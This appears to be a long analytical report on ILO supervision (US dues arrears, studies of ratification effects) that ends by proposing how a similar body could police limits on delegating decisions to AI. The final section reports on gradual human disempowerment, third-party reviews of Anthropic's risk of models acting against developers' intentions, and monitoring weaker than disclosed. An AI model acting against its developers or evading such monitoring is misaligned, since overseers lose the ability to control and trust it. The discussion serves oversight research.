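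The ILO's influence is easier to trace in a 1988 complaint by the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) about a new law that weakened strikes. South Africa was not an ILO member, so the complaint went through the UN's Economic and Social Council, which could refer allegations about UN members to the ILO. In 1991 the government agreed to let the ILO's Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission examine the case. The investigators visited in early 1992 and recommended, among other things, that labour law protect farm and domestic workers.

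By that time COSATU's own campaign, including a strike by two to three million people in June 1988, had already led employers and the government to agree to repeal the worst parts of the law. Nelson Mandela was free and the government was negotiating the end of white rule, which is probably why it accepted the investigators. Their findings mattered more later, when drafters wrote the Labour Relations Act of 1995 with ILO help. South Africa rejoined in May 1994, a month after its first democratic election, and ratified Conventions 87 and 98 in 1996. While South Africa was outside the ILO, the organization could not make the government change its laws, but it kept up contacts with the unions whose allies later came to power.

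### Staying without paying, 2025–2026

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations. That May the ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, told journalists that he was "hopeful" Washington would pay its dues and that he was not planning to revise the budget (Malay Mail, 2025). In January 2026 the White House named 66 bodies for the United States to leave, and Schaefer notes that the ILO was not among them. The United States had announced no withdrawal from the ILO by mid-November 2026. If it gave notice in December 2026, its membership would run until at least December 2028.

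The United States has stayed in the ILO without paying its dues. It is supposed to supply 22 per cent of the regular budget. By 29 May 2026 it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million), according to *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (Le Poidevin and Farge, 2026). Including other members' late dues, the total owed was 368 million francs by July, according to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026), which makes the American share about 70 per cent.

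The ILO has little to fall back on. The ILO says that the Governing Body raised the reserve known as the Working Capital Fund to 44.5 million francs in early 2026, which would replace about six months of American dues. The Governing Body's decisions and forecasts since 2025 show how quickly the position worsened:

| Date | Decision or forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Conference adopts a 2026–27 budget with no increase, even for inflation |
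| November 2025 | The Governing Body backs structural reform; Houngbo calls a shortfall of up to 20 per cent the likelier of two scenarios |
| March–April 2026 | The Governing Body endorses reforms meant to cut regular allocations by about 12.5 per cent, and asks for a plan in case income falls further |
| June 2026 | Staff expect 120 posts to go by January 2027 if members don't pay by September |

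The November forecast comes from The Jakarta Post's *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis* (2025), and the 12.5 per cent figure comes from Co-op News' *ILO restructure puts pressure on co-ops and social economy unit*. Ratopati's *UN labour agency approves reforms following aid cuts* reports that the Governing Body allowed the ILO to freeze contracts while it worked on the reforms. According to IndustriALL, the ILO had already closed about 50 projects and laid off around 200 staff because of the funding shortfall, and could have to cut up to 295 more posts.

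In June 2026 the ILO had not yet set out how the cuts would affect its work in the longer term, and the Governing Body has insisted that reform must respect the organisation's constitutional mandate, which includes supervision. The clearest damage to supervision so far is to the Nicaragua inquiry, which started a year late and on a reduced budget. Some of the Office lawyers who prepare the experts' files could also lose their jobs. Houngbo, re-elected in November with 51 of 56 votes according to the Ghanaian Times (2026), has promised to strengthen supervision and put the ILO's finances on a sound footing (Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026)). Doing both will be hard on 80 per cent of the budget.

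The ILO has some leverage of its own. The biggest contributor usually gets a deputy director-general post, and in April 2026 the ILO gave the post to Sheng Li, an American official. On 1 June it withdrew the appointment because US dues had not arrived. Diplomats told Le Poidevin and Farge that Washington was being asked for at least $50 million.

The rule that takes away a member's vote once it owes two full years of dues could hurt more. TRT Afrika's *UN scraps appointment of a senior Trump appointee over dues* divides the American debt into 173 million francs for 2024 and 2025 and nearly 84 million for 2026. The United States still voted against the platform work convention in June, so the ILO evidently did not regard it as over the limit. But if most of that debt is still unpaid at the end of 2026, the arrears will come to about three years of dues. The United States would find it hard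 to claim the exception for members that can't pay for reasons beyond their control. As the rule is worded, American employer and worker delegates would also lose their Conference votes.

In *U.S. Business Community Urges Trump Administration Immediately Restoring/Continuing Funding* (2026), a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, ten groups including the US Chamber of Commerce warned that American business would lose its vote at the Conference if the United States withdrew. They also pointed out that the administration's own trade agreements require partners such as Cambodia and Jordan to uphold ILO standards. The groups conceded that the ILO needs "deep reforms" in its management.

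Kissinger's notice gave the ILO a deadline and four complaints to address. The present administration has set no comparable terms, so members who want US funding restored don't know what would restore it. Schaefer, who thinks the ILO is useful to the United States but not vital, argues that this indecision has lost the United States influence. The ILO may lose more than the United States does. Helfer (2019), in *The ILO at 100*, observed that international organisations "rarely die, but they often become irrelevant", and a member that keeps its seat without paying can push an organisation towards irrelevance.

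### Does the threat of exit keep supervisors quiet?

The threat of withdrawal probably makes supervisors more cautious. They know that when a government leaves, the ILO loses its dues, its delegates and most of its reports, and workers there lose a place to complain. Schaefer and Pletka thought in 2021 that the ILO was reluctant to confront China over forced labour among the Uyghurs because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with a powerful state. China is now the second-largest contributor, and the ILO depends on it more while American money is missing.

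But the experts have become blunter about China. In their February 2026 report, quoted by Schaefer, they told the government to "immediately cease any discriminatory practices" against Uyghurs and other minorities, and cited evidence that people who refuse labour transfers risk detention. Schaefer calls this more forceful than the criticism China usually gets from UN bodies, and credits the votes that employers and unions hold in the ILO. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts are independent jurists whom no group can outvote. Their independence and their practice of publishing comments without asking governments to agree probably matter at least as much.

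Threats to leave haven't stopped investigations either. Poland threatened to leave in 1983, and the Commission reported anyway. Nicaragua gave notice in February 2025, and the Governing Body decided to set up a Commission a month later. The United States even used its 1975 threat to demand more criticism of the Soviet bloc.

These cases can't settle the matter, because a complaint that supervisors quietly toned down leaves no trace, and because Poland and Nicaragua paid only a small part of the budget. The record of formal inquiries is more telling. The Governing Body decides whether to open them, and governments hold half its votes. Of the largest economies, only West Germany has faced a Commission of Inquiry. China has ratified the conventions on forced labour and discrimination, and the experts have used their strongest language about it on both subjects, but the Governing Body has never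 appointed a Commission to investigate it. Fear of losing China may be one reason. Others are China's allies on the Governing Body and the difficulty of investigating a country that would not let the investigators in.

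## Do ratification and review change how workers are treated?

Most ILO members have never faced a Commission of Inquiry, an international boycott or a dispute over leaving the organization. To find out whether the system helps workers in these countries, economists and political scientists have compared more than a hundred countries at a time, using yearly scores for how well each one protects workers' rights.

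Some researchers have found that ratification is associated with worse treatment of workers, and others that it improves laws but not practice. But workers' rights tend to improve after the ILO publishes criticism of a country, and reports on union complaints have preceded gains in practice as well as in law. These gains are small, though, and may partly reflect how researchers measure workers' rights.

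### Why ratifying states differ from the rest

States choose whether to ratify, and their reasons often affect workers directly, a difficulty statisticians call the selection problem. The United States ratifies only where it believes its laws already comply, so good conditions there after a ratification owe little to the convention. Other governments ratify because a reforming party has won an election or a trading partner has insisted.

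In this invented example, three countries each start with 50 points out of 100 for workers' rights, and ratifying Convention 87 has no effect.

| Country | What happens | Score five years later |
|---|---|---|
| A | A union-friendly party wins power, ratifies the convention and stops police from arresting strikers | 60 |
| B | A military ruler ratifies to win a trade deal, then jails strike leaders | 40 |
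| C | The government neither ratifies nor changes anything | 50 |

A researcher who compared A with C would credit the convention with a 10-point gain, while one who compared B with C would infer a 10-point loss. Both conclusions are wrong, and adding more countries won't correct them if most ratifiers resemble A or most resemble B.

Researchers usually compare each country with its own past, subtract changes that happened everywhere, and adjust for factors such as wealth and democracy. This accounts for differences between countries that stay constant or have been measured, but it can't account for an unmeasured change that coincides with ratification, such as a new minister's plan to break the unions.

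### Does ratifying make things worse?

*The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (Peksen and Blanton, 2017) examined seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011 and found that ratification was associated with less respect for workers' rights. According to Samwer's *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, Peksen and Blanton explain this as "radical decoupling", in which governments ratify to help their reputation and trade, then neglect the rules at home.

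Peksen and Blanton tested for selection and found that a country's earlier treatment of workers did not predict whether it would ratify. They also used countries' general hurdles to ratifying treaties, which affect whether a state ratifies but supposedly not how employers behave. The check on earlier conditions would detect a government that already mistreated workers but miss Country B, where the crackdown came after ratification. The hurdles are an imperfect test too, because a parliament strong enough to block treaties may also be strong enough to protect unions.

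Samwer asked whether the 1998 Declaration had improved the treatment of workers. For the main measure, coders assign each country a score of 0, 1 or 2 from the US State Department's yearly human rights reports. Each additional core convention ratified was associated with a score 0.026 lower before 1998 and 0.036 lower afterwards. A country that had ratified all seven would score about 0.18 lower than one that had ratified none before 1998, and 0.25 lower afterwards. Samwer suggests that former Soviet states had signed conventions faster than they could apply them, and that financial crises hurt workers after 1998.

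This test can't show whether the Declaration worked. It measures how the effect of each ratification changed, but the Declaration applies to every member, including those that have ratified nothing. If the Declaration had improved conditions everywhere, the statistical controls for each year would have removed that improvement along with other worldwide changes.

Samwer also tested the political scientist Beth Simmons's idea that treaties help most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there have both a reason to demand change and some freedom to do so. The estimate for these countries turned positive but was not statistically significant, and on a separate index of union rights it stayed negative. The abstract's claim that conventions "can have positive effects" in such countries is stronger than these results support.

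*International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) lists Bernhard Boockmann's 2010 study of child labour and the minimum age conventions among the studies concluding that ILO conventions do little for workers or even harm them.

The negative results may reflect better information about abuses rather than worse treatment of workers. Ratifying opens a government to review, so abuses that nobody recorded before may reach the sources researchers use to compile their scores.

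### Changing the law without ratifying

Comparisons between ratifiers and other states also assume that a convention influences only the states that ratify it. Son (2023), in *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?*, tested that assumption on maternity leave in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018. The Conference adopted maternity conventions in 1919, 1952 and 2000, and by 2018 no more than 41 states had ratified any one of them.

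Son recorded 544 reforms that raised maternity pay, lengthened leave, covered more women or improved the funding. She then used event-history analysis to estimate how much more likely a reform became in a given year under certain conditions, such as when a state had ratified a convention within the past five years or had recently put one before its national authorities, even without ratifying it. Both ratifying and non-ratifying states expanded paid leave soon after the Conference adopted the conventions.

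Sweden shows why a state might adopt a convention's protections without ratifying it. Its 1954 law offered better pay, longer leave, wider coverage and more generous funding than the 1952 maternity convention required. Sweden never ratified the convention because it makes women stay off work for six weeks after giving birth, and Sweden regards that leave as a right that a mother may decline. China also adopted protections without ratifying. In 1923, after criticism from Britain and others, it issued factory rules that included maternity protection, but it ratified none of the 1919 conventions.

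If this is common, the usual comparison understates what conventions achieve. Suppose the convention in the invented example raised A's score by 10 points, and C's government copied its rules without ratifying and also gained 10 points. A researcher comparing the two countries' gains would find no effect.

Son's result is hard to interpret because nearly all members received each convention at about the same time. Governments voted for those conventions when they were already interested in maternity rights, and that interest may also have led to the reforms that followed. Son adjusted for wealth, birth rates, women's political power and reforms in neighbouring countries, but a worldwide change in attitudes is hard to measure. The data also cover legislation, not whether women received the money. Son (2022), in *Ship of Theseus*, had already argued that it matters how each state translates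 international standards into national rules and carries them out.

### What happens after the ILO criticises a government

In *Compliance without coercion*, Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021) studied published reports instead of ratifications, using data from 1989 to 2011. They found that governments treated workers better after the ILO reported on their violations, particularly where restrictions on workers were severe. Some of the improvement came quickly, and repeated reports over a longer period also helped. The effect was stronger in democracies and in countries with more resources or more labour NGOs.

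The effect was the same regardless of how heavily a country's economy depended on the outside world or whether the ILO added active shaming to its reporting.

The main worry about such a study is that the ILO tends to criticise a country when conditions there are at their worst, and a very bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. Koliev and colleagues report that neither the ILO's choice of targets nor long-term trends in those countries explains their results. According to Ma, they did not separate changes in law from changes in practice.

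### Expert review and union complaints compared

Ma used scores for 177 states from 1985 to 2012 to test separately whether the Committee of Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association improve laws and whether they improve practice. Ma expected the experts, who rely mainly on governments' reports, to improve laws but not practice, and the complaints committee, which hears from unions, to improve both.

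The scores come from an index of 37 possible violations of union rights. Twenty-one concern law, such as a ban on strikes, and 16 concern practice, such as the arrest of union members. Coders look for each violation in State Department reports, ILO reports and a yearly survey by the ICFTU, the ITUC's forerunner. Each violation lowers a country's score by a set amount, such as 10 points for a general ban on unions and 2 for the murder of a union member.

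Ma counted review by the experts as starting once a state had ratified both Convention 87 and Convention 98. Only 23 states reached that point during the period. Ma matched each of them with states that had not ratified both but had similar economies, political systems and human rights records, then compared the changes in their scores. If a ratifier's score rose from 20 to 23 while its matches rose from 20 to 21, the estimated effect would be 2 points.

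To study complaints, Ma counted the new reports the committee published on each country and measured how that country's score changed a year later. Ma adjusted for worldwide changes, each country's usual trend, and factors such as wealth and democracy.

| | Review by the experts | Each new report on a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Up by 0.15 to 0.2 of a standard deviation, but not distinguishable from zero from the fourth year | Up 0.07 points |
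| Practice | About zero | Up 0.11 points |

Ma writes "standard error" but evidently means standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. On that reading, ratification raised the legal score by about one point, when scores in the data run from 0 to 28.5. Ma likens the gain to letting industrial workers join unions where the law had excluded them, but the index gives that change 2 points, so the comparison seems to overstate the gain.

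Ma attributes the fading legal effect to a ceiling, since a country can only reform its labour code so far. But a ceiling would stop the gain from growing, not erase it, because every later year is still compared with the year before ratification. The estimates stayed positive, and 23 states may be too few to estimate the effect precisely. The small sample also makes the result for practice weak evidence that expert review does nothing there, since the analysis could easily have missed a modest improvement.

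The gains from complaints are also small. According to Ma, an average country faced about six complaints over the 28 years, and each lasted two to three years. At one report a year, that makes about 15 reports, which would add roughly 1 point for law and 1.7 for practice. The practice gain is close to the 1.5 points a country would gain if employers stopped dismissing people for joining unions. That would matter a great deal to the workers concerned, but it would not make a repressive country free.

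### How much access do unions have to the experts?

Under Article 23, unions and employers can write directly to the Office, and they do so hundreds of times a year. Debre and Koliev found that most such comments concerned Conventions 87 and 98, the two that Ma studied. The report form for Convention 87, which Ma reprints, also asks governments to pass on any observations that these organisations have made. Ma nonetheless writes of the "virtual exclusion" of third parties from the experts' procedure. Access does have limits, since only nationally representative organisations have a right to consultation and governments can influence whom they consult.

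The experts and the complaints committee both hear from unions, and differ more in how they use that information than in whether they get it. The experts may not return to a subject for years, while the complaints committee keeps pressing a government until the committee closes the case. That persistence may matter as much as the source of the information.

Ma tested whether complaints work better only because they arrive outside the normal timetable, using 1,651 direct requests from the experts about the two conventions. These requests showed no significant link with either law or practice. But direct requests are mostly technical questions, so observations would have made a fairer comparison.

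A better test of the theory would compare expert reviews in which a union had commented with those in which none had. Ma's data and Debre and Koliev's data overlap from 1994 to 2012, so a researcher could combine them. If Ma is right, practice should improve more where a union had commented.

### Could the measurements produce the result?

The index draws partly on ILO reports, so a complaint can affect the score used to measure its effect. While a case is open, ILO documents may supply the evidence of a violation. When the case closes, that evidence stops coming and the score can rise, even if employers and police behave as before.

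Ma repeated the analysis without the violations that only the ILO had documented. The pattern held over the full period, with estimates of 0.10 points for law and 0.11 for practice. For the years up to 2002, however, the practice estimate remained significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept.

This correction removes only the direct overlap. State Department officials also read ILO reports, so a violation found by the ILO can still reach the index through the State Department. Ma notes that the department's pages on Cambodia mentioned the ILO more than four times as often in 2005 as in 1995, and offers this as evidence that governments pay attention to the ILO. The ICFTU both filed complaints and wrote one of the surveys.

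Timing is a bigger problem. If police arrest a group of union leaders in 2001, the committee might report on their union's complaint in 2002. If the arrests were exceptional, the practice score will probably recover the next year whatever the committee wrote. Laws are less likely to improve on their own, because they usually stay in force until someone changes them. This difference could explain why the link between complaints and better practice appeared in every version of the analysis, while the link with better law disappeared when Ma left out the economic and political controls. Ma also tried leaving out Latin America, the source of most complaints, or the best-scoring countries, but this doesn't solve the timing problem.

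Ma also calculated that an unmeasured cause could explain away the results on legal change only if it accounted for more than 36 per cent of the unexplained variation in both complaint reports and legal change. For the results on practice, the threshold was about 47 per cent. These thresholds look far too high. The whole model explains only 3 per cent of the variation in legal change, and applying the standard formula to the published estimates gives thresholds of roughly 5 and 7 per cent. A change of government could plausibly have an influence of that size.

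The finding still deserves some weight because it fits how the two committees work, and because Koliev and colleagues also found that reports precede improvement. It is better evidence that complaints are associated with better treatment than that they cause all of it.

### Outsiders who enforce ILO standards

All these studies look for the effects of the ILO's own procedures. Menashe argues that enforcement now takes place mainly elsewhere, through trade agreements, national and regional courts, company codes, certification schemes and supply chain laws.

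If a trade panel, a court and a clothing brand each used its own definition of freedom of association, governments would face several sets of rules, and each enforcer could choose the definition that suited its interests. That would make it harder for the ILO to fulfill its original purpose of stopping countries from undercutting one another.

Menashe finds that actors outside the ILO increasingly use its conventions, interpretations and monitoring, often without being legally required to. They do so because they want assurance that others follow the same rules, and the ILO's standards are the ones that others recognise. The ILO therefore influences enforcement that it doesn't carry out itself.

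Cambodia is a good example, and Ma describes it in detail. A textile agreement with the United States, in force from January 1999, allowed larger clothing exports if Cambodia substantially complied with labour standards. Neither government could monitor the factories, so they turned to the ILO. Cambodia ratified Conventions 87 and 98 within months, though it had earlier shown little interest in either. ILO staff drafted two decrees on unions and bargaining, which the government issued in November 2001 with only minor changes.

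Ma compared Cambodia with a weighted mix of countries that had ratified neither convention and whose earlier scores resembled Cambodia's. From 1999, Cambodia's legal score averaged almost 7 points higher, but its score for practice was no better. In 2004 the international union federation complained to the ILO about the murder of two Cambodian union leaders.

Ma argues that American pressure alone could not explain Cambodia's new laws, because Canada and Mexico made no similar gains after joining the North American Free Trade Agreement. But under that agreement's labour accord, each country only had to enforce its own laws and was offered no extra exports for improving them. Cambodia had an American incentive, ILO lawyers and expert review at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

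The wider evidence for Menashe's argument still includes little on how workers are treated. A company that cites Convention 87 in its code may still not deal with a union at its suppliers' factories. If ILO standards took effect mainly through trade pressure, reports should also have more effect in countries that depend on foreign markets, but Koliev and colleagues did not find this. This may be because general dependence on trade is a poor measure of pressure over labour rights. Much of Cambodia's incentive, for example, came from the terms of a single agreement.

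### Shaming, technical help and domestic politics

The Conference Committee's hearings may matter even if active shaming appears to add nothing to the effect of reporting. The committee tends to call governments that have resisted written criticism for years, so hearings may look ineffective because they deal with the hardest cases. The possibility of a hearing may also make governments take the experts' comments more seriously, and comparing shamed governments with others can't detect this effect because both groups face the threat. The result does suggest that published observations probably account for much of the system's effect, because they reach so many more countries.

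None of these researchers measured technical help separately. In Cambodia, ILO drafting clearly shaped the law, but enforcing it required inspectors and courts that the country could barely afford. Ma notes that the average civil servant earned $28 a month, while the minimum wage in the textile industry was $45. Koliev and colleagues found that reports work better in countries with more resources, which is consistent with Cambodia's experience, since a government that wants to comply may still lack the means. Their finding doesn't show that ILO assistance supplies those means.

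Domestic politics is the most consistently supported explanation for when supervision works. Reports had more effect in democracies and where labour groups were stronger, which fits Koliev's earlier finding that criticism works better where unions are strong and united. Repression also limits complaints. Debre and Koliev's estimates imply that when an already authoritarian state becomes harsher, the odds that its unions will comment to the experts on union rights in a given year fall by about 40 per cent.

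China is Ma's main counterexample. After the crackdown of June 1989, the ICFTU complained from abroad. By the time the case closed in 1992, the government had named more than 100 detained labour activists and the charges against them. Foreign governments and human rights groups used the list to press for releases, and many activists went free. Ma also credits later complaints with influencing China's labour laws of 1994 and 2007. But the laws had other causes, including the country's move to a market economy, and China still does not allow independent unions. Since 2016, China has refused to send the committee the court judgments in the Guangdong case, which suggests that the earlier cooperation did not last.

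### What the data cannot show after 2012

Ma's scores end in 2012, and those of Koliev and colleagues, Samwer, and Peksen and Blanton end in 2011. They therefore miss most of the reforms in Qatar and Uzbekistan, the dissolution of independent unions in Belarus and the coup in Myanmar. They also predate most of the period in which the Conference Committee has left the right to strike out of its conclusions, so they cannot show whether that omission weakened the experts' criticism. Son's record runs to 2018 but covers only maternity law. Debre and Koliev's data run to 2023 but measure the number of union comments, not how employers and police treat workers.

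For the later years, Ma gives an example instead of estimates. After signing a trade agreement with the EU in 2019, Vietnam asked the ILO how to change its union laws. Its new labour code, in force since 2021, recognises for the first time that workers may set up their own representative organisations. The case supports Menashe's argument about trade, but it provides little evidence of what happens to Vietnamese workers who try to use this right.

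The ILO will introduce its thematic reports in stages from 2027, so researchers could use the differences in timing to test whether the new reporting affects compliance. They would need scores of labour practice that continue past 2012 and cover more than union rights.

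## What could a similar body do for international limits on delegating decisions to AI?

A delegation limit is a rule that forbids handing certain decisions to an AI system, or allows it only under specified human control. A state might require that humans decide whether to dismiss a worker, refuse parole or launch a missile. Like a government that ratifies an ILO convention, one that signed a treaty containing such limits would be making promises on behalf of thousands of managers and officials it can't watch.

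Competition gives companies and states a reason to break those promises. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden AI takeover, because at each step someone benefits from letting a machine decide. A company that kept strict human oversight could fall behind rivals that gave it up, and might not survive. Likewise, if some countries give up the gains from delegation and others take them, the strongest economies could be the ones where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on delegation to be mostly stopgaps that depend on international coordination, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

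Countries seem to gain little by ignoring labour standards, although the ILO's founders feared that longer working hours would give them a competitive advantage. But delegating decisions to AI could be very profitable, and more so each year, depending on the decision. Half an hour of a manager's time is a small expense compared with what a worker loses in a dismissal, whereas a trading firm that made a person approve every order would lose most of its business. Limits are most likely to hold where human review is inexpensive and the decision matters a great deal to the person affected.

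*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The case for limiting automated dismissals doesn't depend on that assumption, because delivery and taxi platforms already use software to suspend workers' accounts.

### What exists in 2026

The ILO's platform-work convention of June 2026, No. 193, is the first binding international labour treaty with express rights concerning automated systems at work, according to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. The text, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), deals with them in three articles:

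- Platforms must tell workers and their representatives, before the work starts, that automated systems monitor them or generate decisions about them, and how far this affects their conditions (Article 13).
- States must take measures to ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly, in line with fundamental rights at work (Article 14).
- Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review "as appropriate" if a system withholds their pay, suspends their account or ends their work. States must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in both (Article 15).

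This is weaker than a delegation limit, because software may still dismiss a driver and a person need only get involved afterwards, if the driver asks. How much that person must do is also open to argument. De Stefano thinks "review" must mean that someone can examine the facts, hear the worker's side and reverse the decision, since a second automated check would repeat the logic of the first. Joyce, who sat in the workers' group, also calls it a right to human review, but the article itself does not use those words.

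De Stefano, who discloses that he advised the workers' side during the negotiations, reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private, so these provisions have a thinner drafting record than the rest. That is worrying after the dispute over whether Convention 87 covers strikes. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* describes the whole text as a compromise in which labour groups gave up some of their demands.

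A ratifying state may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. In its first report, it must list the exclusions, its reasons for them and the views of the organisations it consulted. Later reports must describe any steps to extend the convention to those left out.

Other international arrangements cover AI more widely but involve less scrutiny. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, so governments review one another without a committee of independent jurists. The treaty excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It does not list decisions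 that only humans may take.

Since February 2025, the OECD has run the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which AI developers answer a common questionnaire about how they apply a voluntary code that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers, but companies choose whether to take part and what evidence to offer.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members, who summarise research on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others compare approaches. The resolution limits both to non-military uses of AI. Neither judges a particular country's conduct, and a person harmed by an automated decision cannot start an international case under any of these three arrangements.

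### A named human for every dismissal

Suppose a treaty requires a named person to decide every dismissal. That person must see the evidence, have the authority to refuse, and sign written reasons. Suppose also that a delivery company's software recommends 12,000 dismissals in a year, and one regional manager refuses 30 and signs the rest. She would handle about 55 files each working day, which leaves under nine minutes for each even if she did nothing else.

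The government's own report would probably suggest full compliance, with a law passed by parliament, fines for breaking it, and a manager's name on every dismissal letter. The report form would have to ask for other records to show whether those managers decide anything, and the state would first have to require companies to keep those records.

| Record | Sign that a manager only signs | Why it could mislead |
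|---|---|---|
| Files per manager | More than one person could read | The company can add names without adding attention |
| Time spent on each file | A few seconds, or the same for every file | Managers can leave files open |
| Share of recommendations refused | Close to zero | The software may be accurate |
| Written reasons | The same wording as the software's draft | Another program can vary the wording |
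| Authority to refuse | Refusals need a superior's approval, or count against the manager | Written policy may differ from practice |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. The company in the example could report zero, so the statistic is useful only with a test of what counts as a human decision.

**Expert comment** could supply part of that test. A committee of jurists would notice that the same manager had signed 11,970 letters and ask the government what she sees before she signs. It would also check whether the law defines "decide" or only requires a name. But the jurists couldn't tell from Geneva whether 30 refusals were too few, because the software might make very few mistakes.

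They could ask the labour inspectorate for a blind check. Inspectors draw 500 of the 12,000 recommendations at random, and trained reviewers decide each case again. The reviewers see the worker's account but not the software's recommendation. If they find 10 of the 500 unjustified, the error rate is about 2 per cent, or about 240 recommendations in the year. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is between roughly 120 and 440. The manager refused 30, so even on the lowest estimate she missed at least three-quarters of the mistakes.

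**A public hearing** adds people who can contradict the minister. A union delegate might present the manager's performance targets, which mark her down if she refuses more than one recommendation in a hundred. The committee couldn't verify the document, but the government would have to respond to it in public. If the hearing followed the ILO's model, in which employers help choose the cases and write the conclusions, the employers' group would be judging its own members' practices. It could keep the subject out of the conclusions, as it has done with strikes. Letting the experts list a case without either group's consent would reduce that risk, but employers would still help write the conclusions.

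**A worker's complaint** starts from a single dismissal letter, which may not show whether a person reviewed the decision. A driver may learn that she lost her job for missing a shift on a day when she was in hospital, but careful humans make that kind of mistake too. A union that collects 300 letters can look for patterns, such as dozens sent within the same minute or several repeating an error that anyone who opened the file would have caught. Explanations like those Convention 193 promises would help, although workers get them only on request. The union could also ask a tribunal to question the manager about cases she signed. Ma found that union complaints precede small gains in practice as well as law, which is a reason to include them even if the ILO's experts could do the rest of the supervision.

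**An inquiry** could find out the most, provided investigators had access to the company. They could obtain the software's logs, confidentially interview the manager who approves its decisions, and insert test files containing plain errors, such as a dismissal for missing a shift the worker had actually worked. The manager couldn't know which files were tests, and the company would have to block the resulting dismissal letters before anyone received them. If she approved 45 out of 50 test files, her signature would clearly be a formality.

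A government can refuse entry to investigators, as Poland did in the 1980s. But companies often sell the same software in many countries, so regulators elsewhere may have its manuals and settings. A treaty on AI could copy the ILO rule that requires members to share relevant information they hold with an inquiry.

None of this proves that a manager who reads carefully is judging independently. If the software shows her ten late deliveries but not the broken van, she may study the file for an hour and still reach the software's conclusion. The blind check can catch this because the reviewers also hear from the worker. A company might also name a junior manager mainly so that someone takes the blame, which is a reason for the treaty to hold the employer liable as well.

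### What private access adds

Outside reviewers of AI companies have already had to deal with information that only the company holds. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers that it had not noticed before, according to the same blog. Companies can report embarrassing facts about themselves, but only those they have discovered.

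In October the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

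Readers of the public report could therefore accept the rating and still misunderstand why the risk was low. If it was low mostly because models lacked ability, it may not stay low as they become more capable. The ILO's experts face a similar problem when a government sends them a sound statute but no inspection records.

The October review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that a few days earlier Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, with no right to veto the analysis they published.

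Greater access has produced conclusions that are harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on private data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

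A treaty body could adopt the same arrangement, with experts who see confidential records but must disclose when a finding depends on something they can't publish. Companies would resist, and they could cite Article 24 of Convention 193, which requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. The treaty should therefore state that this protection doesn't cover the records of how a manager decided to dismiss someone.

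The main weakness of the METR model is that it depends on companies' consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. METR has less reason than a supervised government to keep quiet, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier risk report after a critical review. A treaty could oblige each state to legally require companies in its territory to give access for such reviews.

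### Ten doublings between reports

The ILO asks for reports on its fundamental conventions every three years, and AI may change a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's measurements of the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

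Three years contain ten such periods, so if the pace held, task length would grow about a thousandfold between one report and the next. A 27-hour task would become a task of nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, because such trends can speed up or slow down. But even after five doublings, the experts would be reviewing systems that companies had long since replaced.

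AI may not improve as quickly at deciding dismissals as it does at software. METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgment, and the models did worse on it. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether to dismiss someone also takes judgment, and there is no correct answer to check the decision against. A company could still automate the decision badly, and a mistake would harm the worker most.

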